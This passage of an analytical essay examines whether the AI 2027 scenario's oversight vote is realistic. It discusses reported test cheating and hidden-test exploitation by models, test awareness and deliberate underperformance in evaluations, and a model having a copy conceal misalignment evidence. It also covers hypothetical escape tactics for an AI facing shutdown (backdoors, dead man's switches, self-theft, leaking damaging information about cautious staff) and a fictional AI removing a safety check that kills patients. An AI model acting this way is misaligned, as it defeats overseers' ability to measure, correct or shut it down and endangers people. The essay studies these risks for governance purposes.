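His subject is whether AGI is near, and he doesn't discuss branching scenarios. But his argument implies the objection to them, because signs of misalignment are arguable in the same way. One part of his argument now looks weaker. He expected that, until very near the end, people would fear looking foolish if they called AGI imminent. But Kokotajlo and colleagues note that by the time *AI 2027* appeared, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years. Still, the disagreement he expected has lasted. Sarma and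 colleagues report that people with similar training, in the same organisations and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timelines and risk. They warn that this uncertainty may not resolve before important decisions have to be made.

In *AI 2027* the newspaper story works as a fire alarm in Yudkowsky's sense. The company's leaders already know what it reports about Agent-4 because they have seen the memo, but they learn from the story that everybody else now knows too. Anyone in the room who wants to slow down therefore no longer risks being the only one who looks frightened.

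A reader replied to Yudkowsky that people also respond to fire alarms because they have practised since childhood, so training may be the remedy for unclear signals. The nearest equivalent for AI is an if-then commitment, a promise to take a specified measure if a specified capability or warning sign appears. This would spare a committee from deciding under pressure what a sign means, but its members would still have to agree that the sign had appeared.

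More than 100 experts, including the gradualist Sayash Kapoor, contributed to *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science. In it, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe an "evidence dilemma" for governments, in which AI capabilities change quickly while evidence about the risks takes time to collect and assess. A government that acts too early may entrench measures that don't work, and one that waits for conclusive data may leave society open to serious harm. Yudkowsky criticises only the mistake of waiting, whereas Bengio and colleagues take both mistakes seriously and recommend no particular policy.

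Bengio and colleagues don't apply the dilemma to scenario forecasts, but it would be far worse at the speeds in *AI 2027*. A three-month inquiry into a suspect AI system would be quick for most governments, but that is as long as it takes to get from Agent-4 to superintelligence in the race ending. Still, people do sometimes act without conclusive data. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. This puts the burden of proof on the people who want to go ahead, whereas OpenBrain puts it on those who want to slow down.

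### One model, three measurements

Deciding whether a stated capability has appeared can be difficult even with a well-established test. METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, tried to estimate the 50 percent time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. On its standard set of software tasks, METR detected more cheating than it had seen from any other public model in the same set-up. In one task, the model used its intermediate submissions to get information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that stated the expected answer.

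The result depends on how the evaluators score the cheating. METR's usual method counts it as failure and gives a time horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. If the cheating counts as success, the estimate is more than 270 hours. Leaving out the attempts that involved cheating gives 71 hours, but it removes all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, so the interval runs from 13 to 11,400 hours. The upper end is between five and six years of full-time work. The evaluators called none of these figures robust. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, 11.3 hours is roughly level with an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, and 270 hours is nearly seven working weeks.

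The difference would matter to a government that had taken Sarma and colleagues' advice to set concrete triggers for reassessing policy, such as AI systems that can independently complete software projects lasting several weeks. At 270 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol might seem to meet that trigger, although an official could object that succeeding half the time on test tasks is not the same as finishing real projects. At 11.3 hours, it would fall far short. The 71-hour estimate is nearly two working weeks, and officials could argue about whether that counts as several. More testing of the same kind would not settle the matter, because officials would still have to decide how to score the cheating.

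METR nevertheless judged that the model was not significantly beyond other leading systems and would not enable fully automated AI research. It relied on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. This was a sensible response to a failed measurement, and it shows that people can make a judgement without settling every dispute about the evidence. But the trend is a poor guide if progress has just begun to depart from it, as it does in *AI 2027*. OpenAI also had the right to review METR's post before publication. METR says that the review changed none of its conclusions, but it warns the public not to rely on its evaluation as formal oversight.

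METR's evaluators found it reassuring that the model's cheating and concealment were fairly overt and that OpenAI had detected and reported incidents, since this suggests the company would also notice worse tendencies. If future models misbehaved much less, METR says it could become more worried, because those models might have learned to evade detection. The incidents OpenAI reported already include attempts by the model to have another copy of itself conceal evidence of misalignment. A cleaner record could therefore mean either a safer model or one that is better at hiding its misbehaviour, which is a problem for anyone waiting for clear warning signs. OpenBrain's safety team has the same doubt about Agent-3's honesty.

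### Tests that a model can recognise

A model that can tell when it is being tested can produce a clean record by behaving well only during tests. Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya describe early signs of this in OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), which builds on a September 2025 study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour. The researchers tested OpenAI's o3 model for misaligned behaviour at different stages of a period of capabilities training, before any safety training, and examined the reasoning it wrote out before acting. The share of samples in which the model showed awareness of an alignment test rose from 2 to 20.6 percent, although this period of training included no alignment tests. In the finished model, such awareness affected how often it misbehaved.

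The OpenAI researchers then looked at a broader habit they call metagaming, where a model reasons about grading or oversight outside the test's story. In one test, the model records values above a required limit, has strong instructions to pursue a goal, and can falsify the log to avoid a penalty. Misaligned actions fell from 95.2 percent late in the capability training to 0.7 percent in the released model, and metagaming fell from 54.9 to 2.7 percent. The researchers say the model may have learned either to behave well for the right reasons or to stop writing its metagaming down, and they were still working on a way to tell the difference.

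Another test gave the opposite result. The model learns that a high score will block its deployment, and the researchers check whether it underperforms on purpose. Between the same two stages, misaligned actions rose from 1.7 to 10.8 percent and metagaming rose from 23.5 to 54.5 percent. These situations are artificial, and metagaming seems rare in ordinary use. OpenAI confirmed it in about 0.01 percent of conversations in a sample from its internal coding assistant.

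The evidence against Agent-4 is poor partly because Agent-4 reasons in "neuralese", streams of numbers that people cannot read. Kokotajlo and colleagues say that if the AI systems that automate research still reason in mostly faithful English, misalignment will be much easier to notice and their story should be considerably more optimistic. The o3 work partly supports this, since the researchers noticed metagaming by reading what the model wrote. But they found it difficult to tell whether the model believed it was in an alignment test, and its written reasoning did not directly reveal why it took misaligned actions. Readable reasoning would probably give the Oversight Committee better evidence than it has in the story, though its members could still disagree about what the reasoning meant.

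Bengio and colleagues report that AI models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, so developers could miss dangerous capabilities before release. This makes ordering more tests, the most obvious response to doubtful evidence, less useful. In AI 2027, Agent-4 recognises OpenBrain's tests because they are shorter and simpler than its everyday work. A company may have to slow down somewhat, as in the scenario's slowdown ending, before it can find out whether it needed to.

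### What a leak can force

A defender of the branch point can reply that a leak or an incident may force a decision while experts are still arguing. This happens in the scenario, where a newspaper reports Agent-4's abilities in persuasion, bioweapons and white-collar work along with the signs of misalignment. Legislators who care most about jobs then have a reason to demand action, as do those who care most about misalignment or dangerous capabilities, and the White House has its own worries. They can agree that the government must step in without agreeing that Agent-4 is scheming. In the real world, incidents in 2026 led AI companies to pause some of their work.

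The reply explains well what would prompt a decision, but it makes the timing depend on a whistleblower, and OpenBrain has already sidelined or dismissed some of the employees most likely to become one. The committee also can't work out how to vote from public anger. While the evidence is still disputed, the chief executive's compromise sounds reasonable, and members could accept it without realising how much depended on their vote.

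Agent-4 is also unlikely to cause an incident that would force a decision. It doesn't try to escape or do anything else dramatic, because it gains more by keeping OpenBrain's trust and designing its own successor. Clumsier systems, such as those that openly cheat on tests today, are more likely to cause noticeable incidents. Incidents may therefore force decisions about weaker systems, when mistakes are easier to correct, but a committee facing something like Agent-4 would probably have to depend on a leak.

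## How many people and organisations would be deciding?

A leak can force a decision only from people who have the power to make it. In *AI 2027* the Oversight Committee has that power because OpenBrain is well ahead of everyone else. If four companies had systems about as capable as Agent-4, a newspaper story about one of them would not draw the other three into the decision, and a vote to slow down would bind only the company whose contract created the committee. Each company and government would decide for itself, and the outcome would depend on how their decisions combined.

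### A lead of a month or two

The main premise comes from *Thoughts on AI 2027*, an essay by Max Harms published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of superintelligence. Harms, who speaks only for himself in the essay, shares most of the concerns raised in *AI 2027*, but he calls it "very wrong" to imagine one front-runner with competitors at least three months behind. When he wrote, OpenAI had already lost its clear lead, and Google DeepMind and Anthropic were close to it. He expects "slipstream effects" to keep the followers close, as researchers change employers and talk at parties, companies publish results, and spies steal methods. He predicts that rivals will be less than two months behind in January 2027 and that there will be no clear front-runner by August.

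Some details of Kokotajlo and colleagues' scenario support him. In May 2027, OpenBrain's employees still share houses with people from other AI companies, and many of the company's algorithmic secrets are simple enough to pass on in conversation.

Harms finds something like an Oversight Committee plausible and does not criticise the branch point. In the future he thinks most likely, the White House hears that China has taken the lead and starts pushing the American companies to work together. This takes time, during which the companies are building systems like Agent-4. A body able to decide for all of them might form only after the first dangerous system was running.

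Kokotajlo and colleagues replied that most industries have a technological leader, even if only by a few months, and that in a fast takeoff a small calendar lead becomes a large gap in capability. Kokotajlo separately told Harms that the race was closer than he had realised, which counted against this part of *AI 2027*. He still thought it reasonable to guess that within a few years one company would again lead by a couple of months.

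The reply explains why only one company might have an Agent-4 in October. At OpenBrain's pace in September, a month's lead equals about two years of ordinary progress. But when the committee decides whether to stop, the length of the lead matters more than the gap in capability. A rival one month behind on the same path needs one month to reach the point where the leader stopped, however large the gap looked. It would need longer if the leader's advantage had been compounding, as the authors expect, and less time if it had learned from the leader's work. A company with a small lead can therefore have a uniquely powerful system but be able to hold it back for only a few weeks before a rival catches up.

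In the slowdown ending, the President solves this problem by transferring most of the trailing American companies' computing power to OpenBrain. In August 2027, American companies have 70 percent of the world's AI computing power, including OpenBrain's 20 percent, so OpenBrain's domestic rivals hold two and a half times as much as it does. In July, these rivals lobby for immediate regulation to slow OpenBrain down, but they fail because it already has the President's support. By October they have no seat on the committee, although a long slowdown would require either their computing power or their consent.

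Gatlen, a reader who wrote a long response to the scenario, finds its treatment of rivals inconsistent. Small leads are supposed to turn into enormous gaps, yet DeepCent stays close to OpenBrain while no counterpart of Anthropic or Google DeepMind matters. The theft of Agent-2 and China's pooling of its computing power partly explain this, but American rivals also have advantages. They can study OpenBrain's released models and hire its staff, and no company can quickly add to the small number of elite researchers. Gatlen also doubts that a government would favour one company over Google, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI, given their political weight. The committee treats a rival two months behind as a strong reason not to stop. An American rival equally close behind would be just as strong a reason, and the committee could not have dealt with that rival through sabotage or a treaty.

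### Four companies, or four votes

Suppose four developers have the same evidence that their newest systems are dangerous. Each decides independently and has an 80 percent chance of halting. The chance that all four halt is 0.8⁴, or about 41 percent, which leaves a 59 percent chance that at least one carries on. For an 80 percent chance that all four halt, each would have to be about 95 percent likely to do so.

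Suppose instead that the heads of the same four companies sit on a committee that can bind them all, and that three votes are enough to halt. All four vote to halt 41 percent of the time, and exactly three do so another 41 percent of the time, so the committee stops everyone about 82 percent of the time. A joint halt is now twice as likely, even though nobody has changed their mind about the evidence. *AI 2027* gives the choice to a single committee, which makes a slowdown considerably easier to reach than it would be among separate companies.

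Real developers would not judge independently, because they read the same research and could share their test results. Suppose that half the time, a joint assessment leads all four companies to the same decision, which is to halt in 80 percent of those cases. The other half of the time, the companies decide independently, each with an 80 percent chance of halting. All four then halt about 60 percent of the time. If they always agreed, the figure would be 80 percent, the most that agreement alone can achieve. But agreement also makes it more likely that all four mistakenly carry on, raising the chance from 0.2 percent if they judge independently to 20 percent if they always agree.

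Sharing information can also make each company more willing to halt. In the earlier example about Agent-4, one warning sign raised the probability of misalignment from 10 to 25 percent, and three independent signs raised it to 75 percent. If three companies with similar training methods each found one sign and kept it secret from the others, none would reach a 50 percent threshold for halting. If they shared the signs, and each sign was equally strong evidence about all their models, all three would halt.

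Competition makes a halt less likely. A company might be willing to halt only if the other three will probably halt too. If each of those three is 80 percent likely to halt, the chance that all three do is 51 percent, which is just enough. If each is 70 percent likely, the chance falls to 34 percent, and the company carries on. Its rivals can do the same calculation, so doubts about whether one company will halt can lead to doubts about the rest. Even without this effect, the chance that all four halt is only 24 percent if each is 70 percent likely to do so, and 13 percent if each is 60 percent likely.

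The requirement that all four stop is too strict in some cases. A company a year behind the others could keep working for months without building anything as dangerous as what the others had shelved. The argument about large capability gaps is strongest in this case. But if the companies were only a month apart, a single refusal could undo the halt almost at once.

### The curse of acting alone

This problem can arise even without profit or rivalry. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers agents who care only about the common good, each of whom can undertake an initiative that would significantly affect the others. If each acts on personal judgement, the initiative goes ahead more often than it should, because a single agent who overestimates its value can start it.

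*Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) compares the unilateralist's curse to the winner's curse at auctions. The winning bidder may have paid too much, since everybody else thought the item was worth less. Similarly, a developer that continues after its rivals have stopped has the lowest estimate of the danger, and the rivals' decisions are evidence that this estimate is too low.

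The curse applies to continuing with a dangerous system, because one developer is enough to cause the harm. With ten developers instead of four, each still 80 percent likely to stop, at least one would continue 89 percent of the time. The curse does not apply in the same way to halting, because if one company halts alone, the others still determine the outcome. A mistaken halt by one company therefore does little harm to the world, though it does hurt the company, while a mistaken decision to continue may do great harm to everyone.

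The curse also applies to the leak that leads to the October vote. If a hundred people have seen the memo and each independently has a 1 percent chance of giving it to a journalist, there is a 63 percent chance that at least one of them will. Bostrom and colleagues would have reason to worry that such leaks happen too often, but someone who thinks the secrecy was the mistake would be glad that one employee could end it. People's ability to act alone makes a joint halt harder to maintain, but it also makes a public decision more likely.

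Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, which would discourage people from acting alone. For AI developers, this could mean that none continues past an agreed danger sign unless most of the others would. The essay *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* objects that even the principle's proponents concede that the historical record does not support it. This is a fair objection to a general rule, but it is weaker for a system that might be impossible to shut down later, because most of the unilateral acts that proved right could have been corrected if they had turned out badly.

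### Parties, voters and rival governments

Governments and political parties would have a say as well as companies. Richard Ngo, who doubts that takeoff will be fast, thinks political conflict inside each country will shape the choice more than the race between the United States and China. He expects AI to cause serious disruption in both countries well before superintelligence, making both governments cautious. In America he foresees a fight between the parties, with Republicans fearing that AI will repeat the censorship they remember from a decade of social media, and Democrats worrying about the power of entrepreneurs such as Elon Musk. In China, the Communist Party would worry about its control over the population, because AI could give people new ways to express discontent, though it could also help with surveillance.

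Ngo supports this with the example of the Cold War, when conflicts over civil rights and Vietnam often mattered more to Americans than competition with the Soviet Union. He argues that a united America could have raced much harder, and that the country instead raced hardest in the space programme, which was fairly isolated. The example supports him less than he suggests, because domestic conflicts evidently didn't stop the two superpowers from racing to build tens of thousands of nuclear weapons during those decades.

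He is criticising *AI 2040*, in which the central decision is a bargain between two governments, even though Axios reported that the plan has several companies in several countries developing AI slowly. His argument also implies an objection to *AI 2027*'s committee vote, though he does not make it himself. Parties would be fighting over who controls AI and whom it might be used against, and the pace of development could be a by-product. For example, Congress might restrict a company because a majority distrusts its owner, without weighing the risk of misalignment. Historians might later call this the moment when America slowed down, although nobody had been voting on whether to do so.

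*AI 2027* includes domestic politics, but all the pressure ends up in one committee, which then considers a technical memo and the Chinese threat. Harms doubts the process would be so orderly, and complains that the scenario gives the Trump administration a basically sane and predictable AI policy. Kokotajlo and colleagues replied that the quality of the administration's AI policy varies wildly. They pointed out that it had recently turned against letting China buy Nvidia's H20 chips, which suggested it could sometimes take good advice. But one good decision on exports is weak evidence that the administration would carefully consider warnings about misalignment.

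A fast takeoff would leave political parties and legislatures little time to organise, and Ngo thinks the plan underrates his argument largely because it expects superintelligence so soon. If takeoff is slower, as he expects, elections and court cases would probably decide more than any committee.

### Whether Agent-4 would wait for the vote

Everyone considered so far is human, but Agent-4 has more at stake in the October vote than any committee member. Wei Dai asks why Agent-4 lets the committee lock its shared memory. The question is an objection to the scenario's slowdown ending, but it also casts doubt on the vote, because committee members who think they are choosing may already have lost control of the outcome.

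Kokotajlo's suggestion that Agent-4 might be poor at office politics fits awkwardly with its exceptional results on persuasion tests. He added that if Agent-4 could get its way through politics, that would lead to the "race" ending, so Dai's question could be read as an objection to the plausibility of the "slowdown" ending. This defends the scenario as a whole but somewhat weakens the branch point, because the ending would then depend on how persuasive the AI was, and the committee's 6–4 vote would only reflect that.

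Dai doubted that the committee could lock the memory in secret, because the planning, coding and testing would be hard to hide from the system responsible for the company's security.

Kokotajlo had also thought an escape too risky for Agent-4. Dai replied that doing nothing is also risky if the slowdown ending has a significant chance. A simple comparison supports him. Suppose Agent-4 loses everything if it waits and the committee votes to slow down, or if it acts and somebody notices, and is safe otherwise. It should then act whenever the chance of being noticed is lower than the chance of losing the vote. With a committee split 6–4, the chance of losing the vote might be around a half, so even a fairly dangerous plan could be worth trying. A closer vote therefore makes it harder to explain why Agent-4 waits.

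Dai proposed some quieter plans. Agent-4 could hide a backdoor in the network, or a dead man's switch that would act if people shut it down. It could let a competitor steal it and plausibly deny having helped, or leak damaging information about committee members and employees who favoured caution. Kokotajlo said that none of this had happened in the group's tabletop exercises, perhaps because the players lacked imagination. He found the plans plausible, though not clearly low-risk, and called the objection the best the group had received.

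Harms takes a similar view in his MIRI essay. He expects Agent-4 to have read *AI 2027*, to see a shutdown by the committee as a danger, and to escape its data centres as a precaution. If people shut it down anyway, he thinks countries such as India, Russia or Saudi Arabia might gladly run it in return for help with their economies and international standing, in which case a decision in Washington would be only one of many.

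### Three American companies and an AI that resists

The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* changes both assumptions that Harms and Dai criticised. OpenBrain has two close American rivals, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, and Agent-4 prepares for a shutdown. In a comment on the scenario, Kokotajlo admits that the original slowdown ending was flawed because Agent-4 "just rolls over and dies".

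Competition pushes the companies to sell powerful models early. In mid-2027, a hospital network uses NeuroMorph's model to update its medication software. The model removes a safety check to make the software faster, despite having identified a risk of overdoses, and four intensive-care patients die. NeuroMorph withdraws the model, and Congress requires AI companies to hand over their leading models for security tests. This complicates the effect of having four developers, because more companies also mean more products in public use and more visible accidents. The deaths and rising unemployment prepare Americans to take the leaked memo about Agent-4 seriously.

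By the time the memo leaks in October, Agent-4 has already let Chinese hackers steal a copy of itself, much as Dai had suggested, and has formed an alliance with DeepCent's leading AI. No one in the American government knows this. The President orders Agent-4 and Elara-3, the Elaris model, to test each other's alignment. Over a week they run hundreds of tests that would have taken people months to devise. The second company gives the government a source of evidence that the original committee lacked. But Agent-4 has tampered with its own records and casts suspicion on Elara-3, so human scientists find the results ambiguous.

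The White House nevertheless decides that it cannot keep running an AI that is "more likely than not to be misaligned", and the President orders OpenBrain to shut down every copy of Agent-4. This decision is recognisable, and in some ways clearer than the committee's vote, because one person makes it after a formal inquiry, using a stated standard, and the public can read a redacted version of the report. The new Oversight Committee is formed after the President has sold most of OpenBrain's computing power to Elaris.

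The order no longer settles the outcome. Chinese leaders separately decide to freeze the copies of Agent-4 they are running, but Agent-4 has time to send itself to other computers abroad. In November it publishes itself online and offers its services to several dozen governments. More than a dozen countries refuse American inspections and begin to use it. The United States gives its closest allies limited votes on the Oversight Committee, so even the committee becomes larger and more divided. By December, after an Iranian drone attack on an Elaris data centre, the three leading AIs negotiate a settlement among themselves, and Elara-3 persuades the White House to accept it.

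The scenario thus separates the decisions that people recognise as important from those that determine what follows, whereas in *AI 2027* they are the same. Its characters face several recognisable decisions within about two months, but each time they are unaware of an important fact, such as the theft of Agent-4. The story also has only one ending, so readers never see what would have happened if the President had let Agent-4 continue.

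This is only weak evidence about what extra competitors would do, because the scenario also makes alignment slightly easier, the American government somewhat more competent and AI persuasion more important than in *AI 2027*. Readers can't tell which change produced the result. Kokotajlo finds the sequence a bit too fast and too optimistic, although he says similar things happen quite often in the group's tabletop exercises. The scenario's main author was surprised that his story ended so much like the original slowdown, with a treaty enforced by an AI called Consensus-1. He had tried other endings but ran into problems, and he could not tell whether the resemblance reflected something real or his own lack of imagination.

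## Decisions made through many small approvals

By the time the Oversight Committee votes in October 2027, OpenBrain has made many of the choices that put the committee in a difficult position. The company made them one at a time over about nine months, mostly to solve practical problems, and no such committee considered them. The objection is that real companies and governments would keep spreading important choices over routine approvals, and would hold a final vote too late to change much, or not at all. Much of the evidence for this objection comes from *AI 2027* itself, in the months before the story divides.

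### What OpenBrain approves before October

In April, the safety team plans to align Agent-3 with the company's written rules for its models, check that this has worked, and then use Agent-3 to align the next model. The alignment partly succeeds, and the check is inconclusive. Agent-3 may have absorbed the rules properly, but its behaviour would look the same if it were going to act differently when its circumstances change, or if it were plotting and biding its time. The team starts using it on the next model anyway. Kokotajlo and colleagues don't say who approved this, only that most people with access to Agent-3 assume the best because they have no specific evidence of anything worse. That assumption is understandable, since the model is useful and does well in tests, but it makes the check pointless because only proof of misalignment would have stopped the plan. By September, Agent-3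 is in charge of testing Agent-4. Kokotajlo and Lifland write in a footnote that trusting Agent-3's research too much was part of how the company got into trouble.

By May, OpenBrain has avoided tests by Britain's AI institute by counting only release to outsiders as deployment. Safety researchers had worried most about in-house use, where AI speeds up AI research and makes it harder for people to follow. The definition still sounds reasonable, because tests before release protect customers and a model used only in-house has none. Kokotajlo and Lifland describe OpenBrain using the danger of these research abilities as an excuse not to tell the public about them. The British institute has no chance to test Agent-3 or Agent-4 before OpenBrain comes to depend on them. Outside evaluators do get Agent-3-mini, the weaker public model, a week before its release in July. Their preliminary results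 suggest that it is extremely dangerous, because a version retrained on public biological data seems able to guide amateurs in designing a weapon. OpenBrain releases it anyway. The release is defensible, since users can hardly ever trick the model into helping them while it runs on the company's servers, but a week leaves little time to debate it.

In June, OpenBrain decides against starting new giant training runs and instead gives its existing models almost continuous extra training. This is an efficient use of scarce computing power when research is moving at ten times its normal pace. But a giant run is so expensive that somebody has to authorise it, and it produces a finished model that somebody can test. Continuous training has no single start to authorise and no finished model to test. OpenBrain was already updating Agent-2 every day in January, so the results of a week-long safety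 test would have applied to a model seven updates out of date.

The change is less complete than it seems, because according to another footnote, training Agent-4 takes about three weeks on a large part of the company's computers, after its design has shown promise at smaller scales. Someone must have allocated those computers, so OpenBrain still had an obvious occasion to ask whether it should build Agent-4 at all, but nobody in the story asks.

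By September, OpenBrain has handed its cybersecurity to Agent-4. Some copies watch the network for suspicious traffic, others attack it to find weaknesses, and others fix those weaknesses. The choice is natural because Agent-4 is the company's best hacker, but afterward people can hardly investigate or restrain Agent-4 without it noticing.

Kokotajlo and colleagues mostly write that "OpenBrain" makes these choices. This is normal in a summary of a company's year, but readers can't tell whether the chief executive weighed them or a middle manager approved them routinely. The second possibility would better support the objection. If different managers approved the plan for Agent-3, the definition of deployment, the training schedule and the security arrangements, each could honestly say that they had not decided whether to race.

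### Comparing each step with the last

*The Science of "Muddling Through"* (Lindblom, 1959) is the classic account of why officials decide in small steps. Charles Lindblom, an American political scientist, imagined an administrator who has to make policy on inflation. In theory, the administrator could rank every relevant value, such as full employment, fair profits and the protection of small savings, and then rate every possible policy against them all. Lindblom thought this was feasible only for very simple problems. With complex ones, most officials compare a few options that differ slightly from what they already do, choose one, and return to the problem later. He called this "successive limited comparisons", or the branch method, because it builds on the current situation. A series of small adjustments is, however, almost the opposite of a branch point in a scenario.

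The American government in *AI 2027* behaves much as Lindblom would expect, acting through a series of changes to a contract. In late 2026 the Department of Defense hires OpenBrain for cyber work, data analysis and research. In February 2027, a staffer gives the President a memo with options that range from business as usual to nationalising the company. He puts off major action and adds some security requirements to the existing contract. In May the contract requires security clearances, and in October the White House amends it again to create the Oversight Committee, which decides whether to slow down.

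Lindblom defended this method, arguing that officials who take small steps learn from each one and can correct a mistake before it grows. He also argued that people who disagree about ultimate aims can often agree on the next step. He conceded that officials may overlook a good policy because their earlier steps don't lead towards it. OpenBrain's plan for Agent-3 has this weakness. The next step in the plan is to use Agent-3 to align its successor, and stopping to find a better way of checking Agent-3 would mean abandoning the plan.

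His defence works best when officials can see the effects of each step, and still undo it, before taking the next. Narayanan and Kapoor give examples in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay. After the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden fall in share prices in which automated trading probably played a part, regulators introduced circuit breakers that halt trading. A tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous response to infection, seemed accurate in its developer's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals, where people could count the misses.

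OpenBrain gets neither benefit. The fault in April's approval only starts to show in September, when Agent-4 is already guarding the network. In Narayanan and Kapoor's example of self-driving cars, small steps were a safeguard because safety concerns limited how far developers could scale up each round of testing. OpenBrain takes its next step while the evidence is still inconclusive, so its small steps don't provide that safeguard.

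### How warning signs become ordinary

Normalisation of deviance is the process by which an organisation comes to accept repeated warning signs as ordinary because nothing has yet gone wrong. The sociologist Diane Vaughan developed the idea in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her study of the space shuttle that broke apart shortly after launch in January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped through a booster rocket joint that rubber rings were supposed to seal. Engineers had found damage to these rings after earlier flights, starting in 1981, although the design did not allow for any. Each time, they studied the damage, concluded that enough margin remained, and classed it as an acceptable risk. They gradually came to compare new damage with the damage they had already accepted instead of with the original design.

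Vaughan found that people largely followed the procedures rather than recklessly breaking the rules, and that the risk became officially acceptable through those procedures. The evening before the launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters argued against flying in unusually cold weather. Their managers overruled them because they couldn't prove that the rings would fail and the shuttle had survived damaged rings before. On Vaughan's account, years of accepted damage had already shaped what the people at that evening's meeting would treat as convincing evidence, yet anyone writing this as a scenario would put the branch point at the meeting itself.

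Vaughan's book is not about AI, but it suggests how a vote like the one in October could change little. By then the people at OpenBrain have spent months explaining warning signs away. According to Kokotajlo and Lifland, they already had AI lie detectors but ignored them because of their many false alarms. In June they are wary of following Agent-3's advice on company strategy, but they become less wary as its short-term advice turns out well, even though short-term successes are weak evidence about advice whose effects are hard to judge. After the vote in the race ending, anyone who still distrusts the AI hears that nothing bad has happened so far. People also remember that earlier warnings about AI-made bioweapons and disinformation came to nothing.

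The comparison with Challenger has limits. OpenBrain's position is worse in one respect, because engineers could remove the shuttle's O-rings after a flight and measure the damage, whereas Agent-4 has some control over what its overseers see. But organisations also accept many anomalies that really are harmless, and a study of one disaster cannot show how often acceptance ends badly. OpenBrain would have made little progress if it had stopped work for every false alarm. However, its staff are never required to ask whether all the alarms they have dismissed are still acceptable when taken together.

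### Twenty approvals at 2 percent

Suppose a company refuses any step that adds more than a 5 percent risk of irreversible harm, then approves twenty steps that each add 2 percent. The chance of getting through all twenty without harm is 0.98²⁰, or about 67 percent, so the company has accepted a risk of about 33 percent, which its rule would have forbidden in a single step.

With a cumulative limit of 5 percent, the company could approve only the first two steps as planned. Those bring the total risk to about 4 percent, and a third would bring it to 5.9 percent. The company would then have to drop the third step, make it safer, or openly raise the limit. To fit all twenty steps under the limit, it would have to reduce the risk of each to about a quarter of one percent.

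Nobody could estimate such risks to the nearest percent, but the contrast between the two rules doesn't depend on that precision. If each step really adds 1 percent, the total is 18 percent and a cumulative limit stops the company at the sixth approval. If each adds 4 percent, the total is 56 percent and the company has to stop at the second. The rule that applies to each step separately allows all twenty in both cases.

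The figure of 33 percent depends on every step bringing a new risk, however well the earlier ones went. The risk might instead have a single source. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the model is misaligned, and that a misaligned model has a 20 percent chance of causing harm at each step. The first step still carries a 2 percent risk, but all twenty together carry only about 10 percent, because a well-aligned model causes no harm however many steps the company takes. If people would notice any harm at once, nineteen steps without visible harm would be strong evidence of safety, reducing the chance of misalignment from 10 percent to less than 0.2 percent. Pointing out that nothing had gone wrong would then be a good argument. But if a misaligned model would hide the harm until it was too late, as Agent-4 would, those nineteen steps would be no evidence of safety, and the chance of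 misalignment would still be 10 percent.

A cumulative limit would also create a decision point for the company. When the third step brings the total to the limit, somebody has to choose openly between stopping and accepting more risk, even if nothing else about that step is special. This requires someone to keep a total across departments, and nobody at OpenBrain seems to have that job.

### Losing influence without a decision

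OpenBrain's approvals lead to a vote, but Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe how people could lose control of their future without such a vote. They argue that economies, cultures and states serve human interests fairly well partly because they cannot work without humans. In the United States, about 60 percent of national income goes to labour and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of the economy, so companies need people as workers and customers. Governments need people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers.

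If AI systems can do this work better and more cheaply, these ties weaken. A company that insists on close human oversight may lose business to one that doesn't. A government funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens, as already happens in some states funded by oil. Each manager or official is responding sensibly to local incentives. This can happen without any AI system plotting against anyone and without a sudden jump in AI capabilities.

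A remedy for one problem can worsen another. If the state shares out the profits from AI to make up for lost wages, citizens come to rely on a state that no longer depends on them. Kulveit and colleagues think humans could keep considerable wealth while losing their say in how the economy develops, so for some time people might see only growth and better public services.

In January 2025, before *AI 2027* appeared, Kulveit and colleagues argued that the "loss of human influence" could come from "the cumulative effect of many smaller shifts". They were therefore not criticising the committee vote in *AI 2027*, but their argument implies a more radical form of the objection, in which no committee ever considers the whole question.

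This argument is about whole societies, though, and the danger in *AI 2027* arises within a single company in a few months. If takeoff is that fast, a committee might well have to decide long before most governments had automated their tax offices. The argument would then apply mainly to what happens after a vote to slow down. Even if OpenBrain replaced Agent-4 with a trustworthy model, other companies would still have the same reasons to replace their staff with that model.

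*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios, including this one, for assuming uninterrupted technological progress. This matters for branch points because an interruption could give people an occasion to reconsider. If progress stalled for five years, for example, a government might use the time to examine how much it had delegated. If progress were steady, it would have no particular reason to do so in one year rather than another.

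### The last affordable exit

Even a long series of small steps may contain a point after which the losses from turning back are greater than anyone will accept. A branch point could mark the last chance to turn back before then, even if the earlier approvals were routine. This is a good reply, and it fits the timing of the vote in Kokotajlo and colleagues' scenario. In October OpenBrain can still give up Agent-4, which has not yet built its successor. But the reply helps the people involved only if they can tell which chance is the last.

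Whether managers can recognise the last chance to reverse depends partly on how the delay from reversing grows with each approval. Suppose OpenBrain would give up its whole lead over DeepCent, about sixty days, to undo a dangerous series of approvals, but no more. If each approval adds five days to the delay, reversal remains acceptable up to the twelfth. A manager who kept track would see the limit coming, and missing it by one approval would add only five days, so no single chance to reverse would matter very much. Now suppose reversal takes five days at any point up to the twelfth approval and a year after that. The twelfth approval is then a real branch point, but a manager who tracked the delay would have had no warning. The last chance to reverse therefore matters most when the delay jumps suddenly, which is also when tracking it gives the least warning.

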